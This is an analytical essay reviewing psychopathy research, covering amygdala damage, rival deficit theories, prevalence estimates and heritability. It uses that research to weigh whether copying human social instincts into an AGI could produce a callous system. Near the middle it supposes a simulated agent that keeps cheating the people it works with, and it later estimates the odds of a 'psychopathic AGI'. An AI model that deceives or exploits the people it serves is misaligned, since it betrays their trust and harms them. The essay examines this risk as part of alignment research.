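An American woman whom researchers call S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare genetic disease. She feels very little fear. She has handled snakes with curiosity and laughed while walking through a haunted house. She also has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces.

S.M. has amygdala damage but is not a psychopath, which suggests that concern for others does not depend on the amygdala. People who have worked with her describe her as friendly and outgoing, and she is more inclined to trust strangers than to exploit them. Scheffer and colleagues report that their team also tested other patients with amygdala damage, who chose empathy as often as anyone else.

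S.M.'s most famous symptom, her difficulty recognising fear in faces, was largely a problem of attention. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she hardly looked at people's eyes, which reveal a great deal about fear. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. The psychopathic offenders' problem was similar, since they empathised when somebody asked them to.

S.M.'s case shows that a person can live without an amygdala and remain kind, but it doesn't prove that the amygdala has no role in developing concern. The disease probably destroyed hers in late childhood, when she may already have learned to care about people.

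Her case also makes weak amygdala activity in psychopaths harder to interpret. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013) discusses a meta-analysis of 91 imaging studies in which the amygdala was the most active region when people saw signs of fear in others, but was not especially active when they felt fear themselves. The paper questions the second finding because some of the pictures meant to frighten people, such as lava covering a road, were merely unpleasant. A weak response could therefore mean that a psychopath feels little fear, that he does not notice it in others, or that he was looking at the wrong part of the picture. Shane and Groat found hardly any difference between high and low scorers in amygdala response when they just watched unpleasant scenes.

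### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If a weakly responsive amygdala made people callous, an unusually responsive one might make them unusually kind. The psychologist Abigail Marsh has looked for this in people who gave a kidney to a stranger. Donors go through surgery and weeks of recovery for somebody they may never meet, so they almost certainly acted to help someone else.

In 2014 Marsh and colleagues reported brain scans of about twenty donors and a similar number of other people. The donors' right amygdala was larger on average and responded more strongly to frightened faces. In a later study, Marsh's team compared people's brain responses to feeling pain and to watching a stranger feel it. The two responses in the anterior insula were more alike in donors than in others.

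These results fit the idea that concern varies by degree, with psychopaths near one end and donors near the other. They are appealing partly because they complete the standard picture so neatly, which is a reason to be careful. With twenty people in each group, only a large difference is likely to be statistically significant, so the published difference will tend to be an overestimate. Reviewers who discount small studies of psychopaths should also discount small studies of donors. A responsive amygdala may encourage kindness, but S.M.'s case shows that kindness has other sources too.

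### One part or several

Several brain regions seem to contribute to concern for others, and the evidence does not support the claim that psychopathy results from the failure of just one. No region differs reliably between psychopaths and other people on scans, and adults who lose one of the suspected regions do not usually become psychopaths. Deming and colleagues note that patients with vmPFC or anterior cingulate damage rarely show the full set of traits. Losing one region probably weakens concern by an amount that depends on the person's age and what they have already learned.

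Psychopaths' brains must still differ somewhere from other people's, because their behavior differs, but the difference may be too fine for MRI to detect. The smallest volume that a typical functional scan can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Deming and colleagues think researchers would do better to study how large networks of regions interact, and several studies have already linked psychopathy to unusual interactions.

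Researchers may also have studied the wrong parts of the brain. Byrnes thinks the brain's innate drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, older structures underneath the cortex. The audits of the amygdala and frontal lobes did not test that idea. Pieperhoff and colleagues found smaller brainstem volumes in offenders with more antisocial behaviour, but not in emotionally colder offenders.

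The AI argument depends more on whether an AGI would have a single part for concern than on whether the human brain does. If several systems in the brain produce concern, a fault in one may leave the others working, as seems to have happened with S.M. An AGI would lack that protection if its programmers wrote sympathy in as one term of its reward function, and one mistake in that term could remove its only reason to care.

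## Rival theories of what is missing

Several psychologists have proposed that psychopathy has a core deficit, a single underlying difference that accounts for its other features. The main candidates are too little fear, a weak response to other people's distress, overly narrow attention, and too little pleasure in being close to anyone.

### Too little fear

The American psychologist David Lykken thought that psychopaths are born with less fear than other people. Most children learn to behave partly because punishment frightens them. A child who is not frightened keeps doing whatever he enjoys, however often his parents punish him. He never acquires the anxiety most people feel at the thought of stealing or lying. As an adult he is reckless and dishonest, and the threat of prison hardly deters him.

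Lykken published two experiments on this in 1957, which Don Fowles described in the citation for the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998*. In one, a buzzer sounded before an electric shock. Most people soon begin to sweat at the sound, but the psychopaths, whom Lykken had identified by Cleckley's criteria, sweated less. The other used a 20-step "mental maze". Each step offered four choices. One led to the next step, and one of the three wrong choices gave the player a shock. The psychopaths learned the route as quickly as anyone else but were worse at avoiding the shocks, which is a failure of passive avoidance learning.

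Robert Hare and others have repeated the sweating result many times, but sweating is not the same as feeling afraid. Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil (2016), in *Parsing fear*, reviewed the evidence for each separately. They found that psychopathic people have trouble detecting and responding to threats, but the evidence that they feel less fear is much weaker. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, for example, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) paired faces with electric shocks in an experiment on 14 violent offenders. The men's bodies reacted weakly to the face that signalled a shock, yet they rated that face negatively.

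Some people with psychopathic traits may even like being frightened. Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros tested 211 volunteers online for *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025). Those with more Factor 1 traits rated frightening pictures more positively and were slightly quicker to "approach" them when the task required it. But they were no slower to avoid the pictures, and the average rating of the frightening pictures was only 1.78 out of 7.

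Researchers also disagree about which psychopaths lack fear. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), a review of research on male offenders, links weak responses to threat mainly with Factor 1. But in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016), primary psychopaths, who are calm and callous, learned to sweat at a warning of danger while anxious secondary psychopaths did not, which is the opposite of what Lykken's theory predicts.

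A more basic problem for the theory is that fearlessness need not make a person callous. S.M., the woman without an amygdala, feels very little fear but is friendly and trusting. Fearlessness might explain why punishment never taught Peter, the car thief, to stop stealing, but it does not explain why Daniel, the swindler, felt nothing when his victim lost her house. Most people would be upset at causing such a loss even if they were certain of getting away with it.

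### Other people's distress

James Blair's first theory, from 1995, deals with callousness directly. Blair began with animals that fight. A dog that is losing may bare its throat, and the winner will usually stop attacking. Blair suggested that people have a similar reflex, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism, and that a sad face or the sound of crying sets it off. In a typical child it would work like this:

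1. A toddler hits another child, who starts to cry.
2. The crying interrupts the toddler and makes him feel bad.
3. After this has happened several times, he feels bad when he merely thinks about hitting someone.
4. The feeling spreads to other ways of hurting people, and becomes the basis of guilt and sympathy.

A child without the reflex still learns that hitting makes people cry, but he has no reason to mind. He may grow into an adult who hurts people whenever it is useful to him. The best evidence for this is Blair's 1997 experiment, in which psychopathic offenders reacted less than other men to pictures of people in distress.

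The reflex could not explain why psychopaths also learn badly from shocks and losses of their own. Blair's later theory, the integrated emotion systems model, explains both problems. The amygdala learns which things lead to good or bad outcomes, and regions at the front of the brain use this learning to choose between actions. Another person's tears and an electric shock are both bad outcomes, so a child whose amygdala forms only weak links between actions and bad outcomes will learn too little from either. Rothemund et al. (2012) add that on this model a psychopath should have no trouble understanding what leads to what. The knowledge would just have little emotional force for him.

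The model brings together many findings, including poor learning from unpleasant events, weak startle responses to threatening pictures, trouble recognising negative expressions, and weak bodily reactions to unhappy voices (Blair and Morton, 2006). Its prediction about fearful faces does not always hold. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) compared how quickly 21 psychopathic offenders and 43 others responded to different expressions. The data were about five times more likely if psychopathy made no difference to the effect of the expression than if it did. The imaging evidence for a faulty amygdala is also weak.

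### Eight numbers

*Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) reports the experiment that people cite most often for the integrated model. Nineteen psychopathic men and 21 others played a computer game. On each turn, one of eight numbers appeared on the screen, and the player could press the space bar or do nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers won him 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost him the same amounts. Doing nothing left his score unchanged. He had to find out which numbers were which by pressing.

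Each of the eight numbers appeared ten times, making 80 turns. Somebody who always pressed would both win and lose 4,101 points in each round of eight numbers, finishing with zero. Somebody who had learned to press only for the four winning numbers would gain 4,101 points a round. Pressing for a losing number is a passive avoidance error, and failing to press for a winning one is an omission error.

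The psychopathic men made more passive avoidance errors than the comparison group. The size of the prize influenced how both groups responded to winning numbers. But the size of the loss influenced only the comparison group, who learned to avoid numbers with large losses better than those with small ones, while the psychopathic men seemed to treat a loss of 2,000 points much like a loss of one.

Berg used this result to explain the antisocial side of psychopathy. Society enforces most of its rules by punishing people who break them, so somebody who learns little from punishment may never learn the rules. He called the finding well replicated, but De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, got a different result with the same eight-number game. They tested 45 violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder, 17 of whom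 scored at least 25 on the PCL-R, and 21 men with no criminal record. The offenders tended to make more passive avoidance errors than the men with no record, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The psychopathic offenders did no worse than the other offenders, and the size of the loss did not reliably affect performance in any group.

De Brito and colleagues studied so few men that they could have missed a difference between the two groups of offenders. Still, their result suggests that poor learning from punishment goes with a violent and antisocial life, whether or not the person is cold. That is compatible with Berg's use of the finding, since he was explaining Factor 2, but it is harder to reconcile with Blair's view that the same fault produces callousness.

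Even the original result does not favour Blair's model over its rivals. Lykken would say the losses did not frighten the men, and Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, would say the men were concentrating on winning.

### Attention

Newman's response modulation hypothesis is that psychopaths can feel fear and sympathy but fail to notice the things that would arouse those feelings. Once they are pursuing a goal, they barely notice information unrelated to it. A psychopathic burglar intent on a safe does not take in the family's photographs or the noise on the stairs, so he carries on. Over years of this, he hurts many people and learns little from the consequences.

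The best evidence comes from experiments that vary people's goals. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 prisoners a task in which they had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. In one version they could win or lose money, and in the other they could only lose it. Psychopaths made more passive avoidance errors than other prisoners when there was money to win, but did just as well when they could only lose. This is a serious problem for Lykken. If psychopaths did badly because losses did not trouble them, they should have done at least as badly when there was nothing to win.

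In *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011) then measured fear itself in 87 prisoners. They showed the prisoners signs of a threat and recorded how hard each one blinked at a sudden noise, because frightened people blink harder. The prisoners had to attend either to the threat or to something else, and the threat appeared either early or late. Psychopaths overall showed weaker fear in only one of these four combinations, when the threat appeared after they had begun to concentrate on something else. In another, the response was weak only in psychopathic men who also had good working memory, perhaps because they were better at keeping their minds on the task.

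The theory also fits the experiments in which psychopathic offenders empathised when told to. But *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 samples, totalling 7,340 participants, and found only a modest correlation, 0.20, between psychopathy and the difficulties that Newman describes. There were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true correlation may be lower. Smith and Lilienfeld concluded that the theory conflicts with several replicated findings and probably cannot explain psychopathy by itself.

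Daniel is a good example of what an explanation based on inattention leaves out. A swindler who befriends people for months has to think constantly about their feelings, hopes and worries, because his fraud depends on them. If inattention were his only problem, he ought to feel a great deal of sympathy for his victims.

### Little pleasure in closeness

In 2019 Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner argued that psychologists had paid too little attention to pleasure, compared with unpleasant feelings such as fear, distress and loss. In their theory, callous-unemotional traits develop in children who are both unusually fearless and unusually indifferent to closeness. Most babies enjoy smiles, cuddles and shared games. A baby who enjoys them less will seek them less, and his parents may respond with less warmth. As he grows up, his parents' disapproval bothers him little, because he never much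 valued their affection. He has no reason to work for another person's happiness, and he is interested in people mainly for what he can get from them. Because he is also fearless, punishment does not make up for this indifference.

Most people find it hard not to join in when they hear others laugh. In 2017 Elizabeth O'Nions, Essi Viding and colleagues studied this response by scanning the brains of boys aged 11 to 16 while they listened to recordings of real laughter, posed laughter and crying. Some of the boys had behaviour problems and strong callous-unemotional traits, some had behaviour problems without those traits, and some had neither. After the scan the boys heard the sounds again and rated how much each one made them want to join in.

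The callous boys felt less desire to join in with the laughter than the boys without behaviour problems did. Their brains also responded less in the anterior insula and a region that helps prepare movements, both of which may be involved in making laughter contagious. They could tell real laughter from posed laughter about as well as the others.

The experiment cannot show that weak pleasure in company made these boys callous. A boy whose classmates dislike him may stop enjoying their laughter, and some of the differences in brain activity also appeared, less strongly, in the disruptive boys who were not callous. The comparison with autism is a stronger objection. Sun, Lukkarinen and colleagues found that autistic men also respond weakly to laughter, yet autistic boys seem to care about a victim's feelings as much as other boys do. A weak response to laughter therefore does not seem to be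 enough to make someone callous. The theory needs another factor, and fearlessness is a doubtful candidate.

### Broken parts or unusual settings

All these theories describe psychopaths as lacking something. Byrnes objected to this framing in his comment on Berg's post. He pointed out that if most people like scary films and he does not, somebody could say that "Steve has a deficit in enjoying-scary-movies", when his brain may just have an unusual setting.

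Byrnes applied the same reasoning to the eight-number game. Perhaps things that most people find very unpleasant are only slightly unpleasant to an impulsive psychopath. The players may also have cared more about having fun than about their score. He suspected that in other games the same indifference to losses would be an advantage. If a coin toss costs a dollar to enter and pays $2.50 for heads, the average profit is 25 cents, so it is worth playing repeatedly. Someone who is upset by losing may give up after three tails, while someone who doesn't mind will keep playing and make more money.

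Berg and Byrnes also disagreed about how children learn to be good. Berg thought that small social punishments, such as loneliness after a fight, teach toddlers not to hurt each other, and that a child who cannot learn from punishment does not learn this. Byrnes replied that such a child may learn well but not find the experience unpleasant. He also doubted that deliberate rewards and punishments from parents matter much, since twin and adoption studies find that growing up in the same home has little effect on adult behaviour. He predicted that a psychopath raised entirely with kindness and rewards would still be a psychopath.

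Berg had in fact allowed for both possibilities, and thought that psychopaths probably feel punishment less and also learn less from it. A little mathematics shows how these differ. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, used a standard rule from reinforcement learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate of how good an action is and corrects it after each outcome:

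new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (felt value of the outcome − old estimate)

The felt value is how good or bad the outcome is for this particular learner. The learning rate is the fraction of each surprise that goes into the new estimate. Suppose three people start with an estimate of 0 for some action, and are punished every time they do it:

| Learner | Felt value | Learning rate | Estimate after 1 punishment | After 10 | After 50 |
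|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Slow to learn | −1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.65 | −0.99 |
| Barely minds | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

After one punishment, a person who learns slowly looks the same as a person who barely minds being punished. After fifty, the slow learner has almost caught up with an ordinary learner. The person who barely minds still thinks the action is only slightly bad, and he is right, given how little the punishment bothers him.

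Oba and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the choices of 98 Japanese students, who learned by trial and error when to press a key to win 10 yen or avoid losing it. Students with more psychopathic traits performed as well as the others, but the model suggested that they had a lower learning rate only after they had avoided a loss. This favours Berg's idea of slow learning over Byrnes's idea of mild punishment, but only weakly, because the participants were students who had no visible difficulty with the task.

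An older experiment supports Byrnes. As Arnett et al. recount, in 1970 Frank Schmauk gave prisoners a version of Lykken's maze in which a wrong move could bring an electric shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", or the loss of money. Psychopaths with low anxiety sweated less than other men before a possible shock or rebuke, and were worse at avoiding them. When they stood to lose money, they sweated and learned normally. This makes sense if they cared about money but not much about pain or a stranger's opinion, and a general inability to learn from punishment cannot explain it.

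The prisoners in Newman and Kosson's study did have trouble avoiding losing money when they could also win it. So attention may be part of the explanation, along with the settings. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) suggests, based on the research, that emotional problems in psychopathy arise through several processes rather than from a single underlying deficit.

### Which drive concern depends on

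The following comparison of the psychologists' theories with Byrnes's two drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, is speculative. The psychologists were not writing about these drives, and nobody has tested how the theories correspond to them.

Blair's violence inhibition mechanism looks like the painful half of Sympathy Reward, since it makes another person's distress unpleasant. The boys who did not want to join in with laughter may have had a weak version of the pleasant half. Closeness may also matter because, in Byrnes's account, both drives work mainly through people one likes or admires, so a child who never came to like anybody would rarely feel either.

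Schmauk's prisoners were unmoved when the experimenter told them they were wrong, which may mean they had weak Approval Reward. But the experimenter was a stranger, and they had no particular reason to want his approval. Psychopaths do care about some kinds of regard. Many are grandiose, and the callous boys Jones and colleagues tested cared more than others about being the boss. Psychopaths may want to impress people without caring whether those people think they are decent.

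Fear may help Approval Reward to work, although it is not itself a social drive. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. Somebody with little fear might find that picture easy to ignore, which would make him shameless but still able to feel sorry for people.

Attention might determine how often either drive has any effect. But Byrnes tentatively suggested that people think about other minds because it feels good. If so, a psychopath's narrow attention could result from weak drives.

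| Theory | Possible effect on Byrnes's drives | What a copy would have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Low fear | Shame and disapproval deter less | How bad a predicted punishment seems |
| Violence inhibition | Another's pain is not unpleasant | Recognising distress, and making it count against an action |
| Integrated emotion systems | Both drives respond, but teach too little | Learning which actions lead to which feelings |
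| Attention | Both drives are seldom triggered | Letting other people's feelings interrupt a plan |
| Closeness | Another's joy is not pleasant, and few people become friends | Making company and shared happiness rewarding |

Concern for others probably depends most on Sympathy Reward, which would favour the theories about distress and closeness. A lack of fear or attention can explain why someone is reckless or thoughtless, but a person could be cautious and attentive and still not care about others. The theories that best explain callousness do not have the best evidence, because psychologists have run far more experiments on shocks, threats and lost money than on whether people enjoy each other's happiness.

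The uncertainty matters to an engineer because each fault needs a different repair. Suppose a simulated agent keeps cheating the people it works with. If it is slow to learn, more training will help. If it fails to notice that they are upset, its designers can make it check for distress before it acts. If it notices their distress but the distress doesn't matter to it, the same check will give it better information about its victims. Heavier penalties might stop the cheating in all three cases, so the designers could not identify the original fault just by testing whether the cheating had stopped.

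## How common psychopathy is and what that says about evolution's reliability

The third premise of the AI argument is that faults in the social instincts arise easily, even in brains that evolution has shaped for social life. The obvious evidence is the number of psychopaths, but estimates vary widely, and some evolutionary theorists deny that psychopathy is a fault at all. If one person in a hundred does grow up without concern for others because of such a fault, evolution seems to fail about 1% of the time, and engineers with a rough copy of its work would presumably fail more often.

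### Counting psychopaths

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and hospitals. They estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths, but the rate in individual samples ranged from zero to 21%. The combined rate was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its short version and 5.4% in studies that used other measures.

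Some of this disagreement comes from researchers using different cutoffs. In two of the studies, students counted as psychopaths if they scored 3 or more on at least eight of sixteen questionnaire items. In several others, anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the questionnaire's average counted. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people will be above this second cutoff, however kind or cruel the population is. Researchers can use it to test whether advertising workers score higher than other people, but not to estimate how many psychopaths there are.

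The PCL-R does not have this problem, but the 1.2% estimate is still uncertain. It comes from only about 1,600 people, and the true figure could plausibly be from 0 to 3.7%. One of the studies left out men with antisocial personality disorder, who are among the most likely to score high, and another assessed only managers and executives.

*Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (Coid, Yang and colleagues, 2009) may be the best single survey. It assessed 638 people aged 16 to 74 in British households, using the short version of the checklist, and put the rate at 0.6%, equivalent to about four people in the sample. That rate may be too high, because the survey used a cut-off of 13, whereas Sanz-García and colleagues note that researchers commonly require 18 for psychopathy and treat 13 as a milder, "subclinical" level.

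The combined rate also depended on who took part. It was 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among people who worked for particular organisations. The last figure comes from three studies with 668 people in total, so it is weak support for the idea that psychopaths do well in business.

Rates are higher in prison, and higher among men than women:

| People assessed | Men | Women |
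|---|---|---|
| General population, various measures | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| North American prisoners, PCL-R score of 30 or more | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| Prisoners in England and Wales, PCL-R score of 30 or more | 7.7% | 1.9% |

The last row comes from *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales*, and the others from Sanz-García and colleagues. The figures for men in general and for men in English and Welsh prisons probably do not measure the same thing, because at face value they imply that both groups are equally likely to be psychopaths, which is hard to believe. *Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness* gives much lower rates for the general population, 1–2% for men and 0.3–0.7% for women.

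The choice of cut-off also greatly changes the measured rate of psychopathy in prisons. In a Spanish sample, *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* found that 13.7% of inmates scored at least 30, but 39.2% scored at least 25, a cut-off that some European researchers prefer. The sex difference is uncertain for another reason, which is that psychologists developed the checklist mainly with male prisoners. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* warns that psychopathy may look different in women, so the checklist could miss some women who have it.

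These figures don't measure how many people lack concern for others. The PCL-R counts people like Peter, the car thief, and misses callous people who obey the law, so the proportion with very little concern could be higher or lower than 1.2%. One survey of 33,016 people in 58 countries separately estimated how many scored high on each group of traits, including the emotional ones, but Sanz-García and colleagues had to exclude it because it did not define psychopathy. For the AI argument, a survey of that kind would be more useful than another estimate of how common psychopathy is.

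### Genes and upbringing

Evolution can only act on a trait if differences in it are partly genetic. Researchers usually test this with twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If a trait has a correlation of 0.7 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, the simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genes, is:

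heritability = 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 60%

The identical twins' correlation of 0.7 leaves another 10% for the shared environment, which is whatever in their upbringing makes children from the same home alike. The remaining 30% covers everything else, such as illnesses, friends, luck and measurement error.

In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins. They picked out children with very high callous-unemotional ratings and measured how callous their twins were. If genes matter, an identical twin should be nearly as callous as the first child, and a fraternal twin closer to average. They concluded that genes strongly influence extreme callousness. They also found that among callous children, antisocial behaviour was extremely heritable and the shared environment had no influence on it.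 Among antisocial children who were not callous, genes and the shared environment both had a moderate influence.

Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed twins from the same project to age 16, using their mothers' ratings. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in how callous the children were at the start, but 43.6% of the differences in how they changed afterwards. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* reports estimates lower than the 76.5% figure, ranging from 42% to 68% for callous-unemotional traits.

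These results seem to support Byrnes's prediction that a psychopath raised entirely with kindness would still be a psychopath, but they don't establish it, because heritability describes differences between people in a particular population, not what would happen if their circumstances changed. If every child in a town had the same excellent reading teacher, differences in reading would be almost entirely genetic, even if none of the children would have learned to read without the teacher. Similarly, nearly all the twins grew up with people who looked after them, and a twin study cannot show how much of their concern for others depended on that.

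Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) describes one by Hyde and colleagues, who followed 561 children adopted soon after birth. Children whose biological mothers reported serious antisocial behaviour were somewhat more callous at 27 months. The researchers also filmed many of the adoptive mothers tidying up with their children for three minutes and counted how often each mother praised her child with phrases like "good job". Among children whose adoptive mothers praised them a lot, the biological mother's history no longer predicted callousness.

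The twin and adoption results need not conflict. If warmth mainly helps children who have inherited a risk, identical twins who share that risk will both benefit from a warm home, while fraternal twins who inherited different risks will respond differently. The usual twin analysis would count this as a genetic effect, although the parents' warmth contributed to it.

*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (Waller et al., 2016) studied the same families and found that fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless children, who tended to become callous. Positive parenting by the adoptive mother weakened this link. Biological mothers who were low in affiliation, or friendliness towards others, also had more callous children. This fits the theory that callousness develops from fearlessness combined with indifference to closeness, although the children's own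 affiliation did not explain why less affiliative mothers had more callous children.

However, nobody has yet shown that warm parenting at eighteen months prevents adult psychopathy. The effects in the adoption study were small, few of the children had serious problems, and the adoptive families were unusually well off. *Annual Research Review* notes that callous behaviour as early as age three predicts callous traits later in childhood, but children can still change a good deal.

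Severe neglect is a stronger test of what upbringing can do. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned young children from orphanages either to foster families or to the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about twelve, boys assigned to foster families had fewer callous traits than boys assigned to the usual care. Because the assignment was random, genes are unlikely to explain the difference.

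Abuse within families is harder to interpret, because violent parents also pass on their genes. *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* (2021), which covered 47 studies and 12,737 people, notes that researchers disagree about how maltreatment affects the different groups of psychopathic traits. Maltreatment may matter more in cases like Peter's than in cases like Daniel's, since a bad home generally predicts bad behaviour in children but seems not to predict it in callous ones.

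Twin studies also do not identify the genes involved. Ene and colleagues cite reports that particular variants increase the risk of callousness in children who are poor or have harsh parents, but findings about single genes in psychiatry have often failed to replicate. Genome-wide studies, which test very large numbers of variants at once, have generally found that differences in behaviour reflect many variants, each with a tiny effect, and this is probably true of callousness too.

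### Accident or strategy

Psychopathy might be an accident. Every child is born with some new mutations, and infections, malnutrition or a shortage of oxygen can disturb a brain's development. Natural selection removes harmful mutations slowly, especially if each does only a little damage, so every generation has some. On this view, a psychopath's social instincts have failed to do what they evolved to do, and the proportion of people who are psychopaths is a rough guide to how often this happens.

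The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that psychopathy is a way of life that natural selection has kept because it benefits those who practise it while it is rare. *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, 2021) explains how this could work. Cheats do well when nearly everybody else is trusting. As cheats become more common, people grow wary and cheats meet one another more often, so cheating becomes less successful. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection.

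For example, suppose honest people in some tribe raise four children each. A lone cheat, surrounded by trusting neighbours, raises five, but each cheat raises half a child fewer for every 1% of the tribe who are cheats. Cheats therefore become more common when they make up 1% of the tribe and raise 4.5 children each, and rarer when they make up 3% and raise 3.5. Their share settles at 2%, where they raise four children each, the same as honest people. Selection then keeps cheats in the tribe indefinitely, without any of them having a defect.

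Mealey applied this mainly to primary psychopaths, whose coldness she thought was inherited. She thought secondary psychopaths had a more flexible strategy, which a harsh environment could bring out in people who would otherwise have been honest. Ene and colleagues discuss a related theory in which early stress pushes children towards a "fast" life, where they put more effort into finding mates and less into raising offspring.

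The low rate of psychopathy fits either view, since harmful accidents and successful cheats should both be rare. Pullman and colleagues cite other evidence for Mealey's view. People with higher psychopathy scores tend to have more children, which is unusual for a serious mental disorder. Psychopathic offenders are also no more likely than other offenders to harm their relatives, which is what selection would favour, because relatives share their genes. But the evidence about children is partly circular where researchers measured psychopathy with the PCL-R, since promiscuity and a string of short marriages raise the score.

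Ene and colleagues have more general doubts that psychopathy is an inherited cheating strategy. The best examples of such strategies come from animals like the bluegill sunfish, whose large males guard nests while small "sneaker" males dart in to fertilise the eggs. These males are distinct types, whereas psychopathic traits seem to vary continuously and to depend on many genes and circumstances, which makes a fixed strategy less plausible. Biologists also have little evidence of such strategies in highly social species.

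### Left-handed psychopaths

Pullman and colleagues tested the two views by looking at handedness in psychopaths. About 10.6% of people are left-handed. Left-handedness and mixed-handedness are somewhat more common in people whose brains had trouble developing, including people with schizophrenia. Psychopaths should also be less likely to be right-handed if psychopathy results from similar trouble, but as likely as other people if it is a healthy strategy.

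The researchers combined 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. They measured differences with Cohen's *d*, which is 0 when two groups are the same. For schizophrenia, *d* is about 0.24, enough to raise a rate of 10.6% to roughly 15.5%.

| Comparison | Difference (*d*) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Community members high and low in psychopathy | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
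| Psychopathic and other psychiatric patients | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

Psychopaths were not significantly less likely to be right-handed in any of these comparisons. But the first and last ranges include 0.24, so those two comparisons could have missed a difference as large as the one in schizophrenia. The second range only just excludes 0.24.

Among offenders, Factor 1 scores had no statistically significant relationship with handedness. With all the studies included, high scorers seemed less likely to be right-handed (0.10). After the researchers removed one study as an outlier, high scorers seemed more likely to be right-handed (−0.27), which would fit Mealey's theory well, but the removed study had supplied 420 of the 626 offenders.

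Most of the studies also did not report whether the psychopaths had another mental illness, and none directly compared psychopaths who had no other illness with people who had a major one. Handedness is a very indirect sign of how a person's brain developed. A mutation that weakened the pleasure of company, for example, might not affect which hand a person writes with. The result is therefore evidence against a broad disturbance in psychopaths' brains before birth, but hardly against a more specific fault.

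It also doesn't show that selection favoured psychopathy. Pullman and colleagues point out that every useful trait varies around its typical form and may do harm at the extremes, as when a bone is too dense. Psychopaths could be people at the low end of the ordinary variation in concern for others, with neither a broken mechanism nor a special strategy. This would fit the continuous scores and Byrnes's idea of unusual settings. It seems the most likely of the three explanations, although nobody has tested it well.

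The proportion of people who are psychopaths is an error rate only under the first explanation. If Mealey is right, psychopaths are not errors. If they are the low end of a normal range, the rate mostly depends on where psychologists set the cutoff. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it is kind, and that has included a good deal of cruelty by people who are not psychopaths.

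### From people to an AGI

Suppose, despite all this, that 1.2% of people have too little concern for others to be safe with great power. The implications for an engineered copy of the social instincts depend on how concern varies among people. The simplest assumption is that it follows a bell curve, which would put the lowest 1.2% at least 2.26 standard deviations below the average.

Now imagine many AGI designs whose concern varies as much as people's does but has a different average. If their average is *d* standard deviations lower than the human one, the proportion below the same line is:

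proportion = Φ(*d* − 2.26)

Φ stands for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The table shows the results for three estimates of the human rate:

| Average concern of the designs | Human rate 0.6% | Human rate 1.2% | Human rate 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Same as people | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One standard deviation lower | 7% | 10% | 24% |
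| Two standard deviations lower | 30% | 40% | 62% |

The disagreement over prevalence matters much less here than how accurately engineers copy human social instincts into AGI. With a human rate of 1.2%, the risk of a psychopathic AGI could be under one in a thousand or as high as two in five, depending on whether the engineers made the average design kinder or colder than people. Until somebody knows how far off the copy is, and in which direction, the human rate gives almost no information about AGI.

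The bell curve is also a generous assumption, because humans differ only in small ways. Suppose a hundred genes each raise or lower a person's concern by the same amount, with even chances. An average person has fifty that raise it and fifty that lower it, while someone at the 1.2% line has about 39 that raise it and 61 that lower it. So even a psychopath has inherited most of the usual mixture. A person whose hundred genes all lowered concern would be ten standard deviations below average, far outside the range ever seen in humans.

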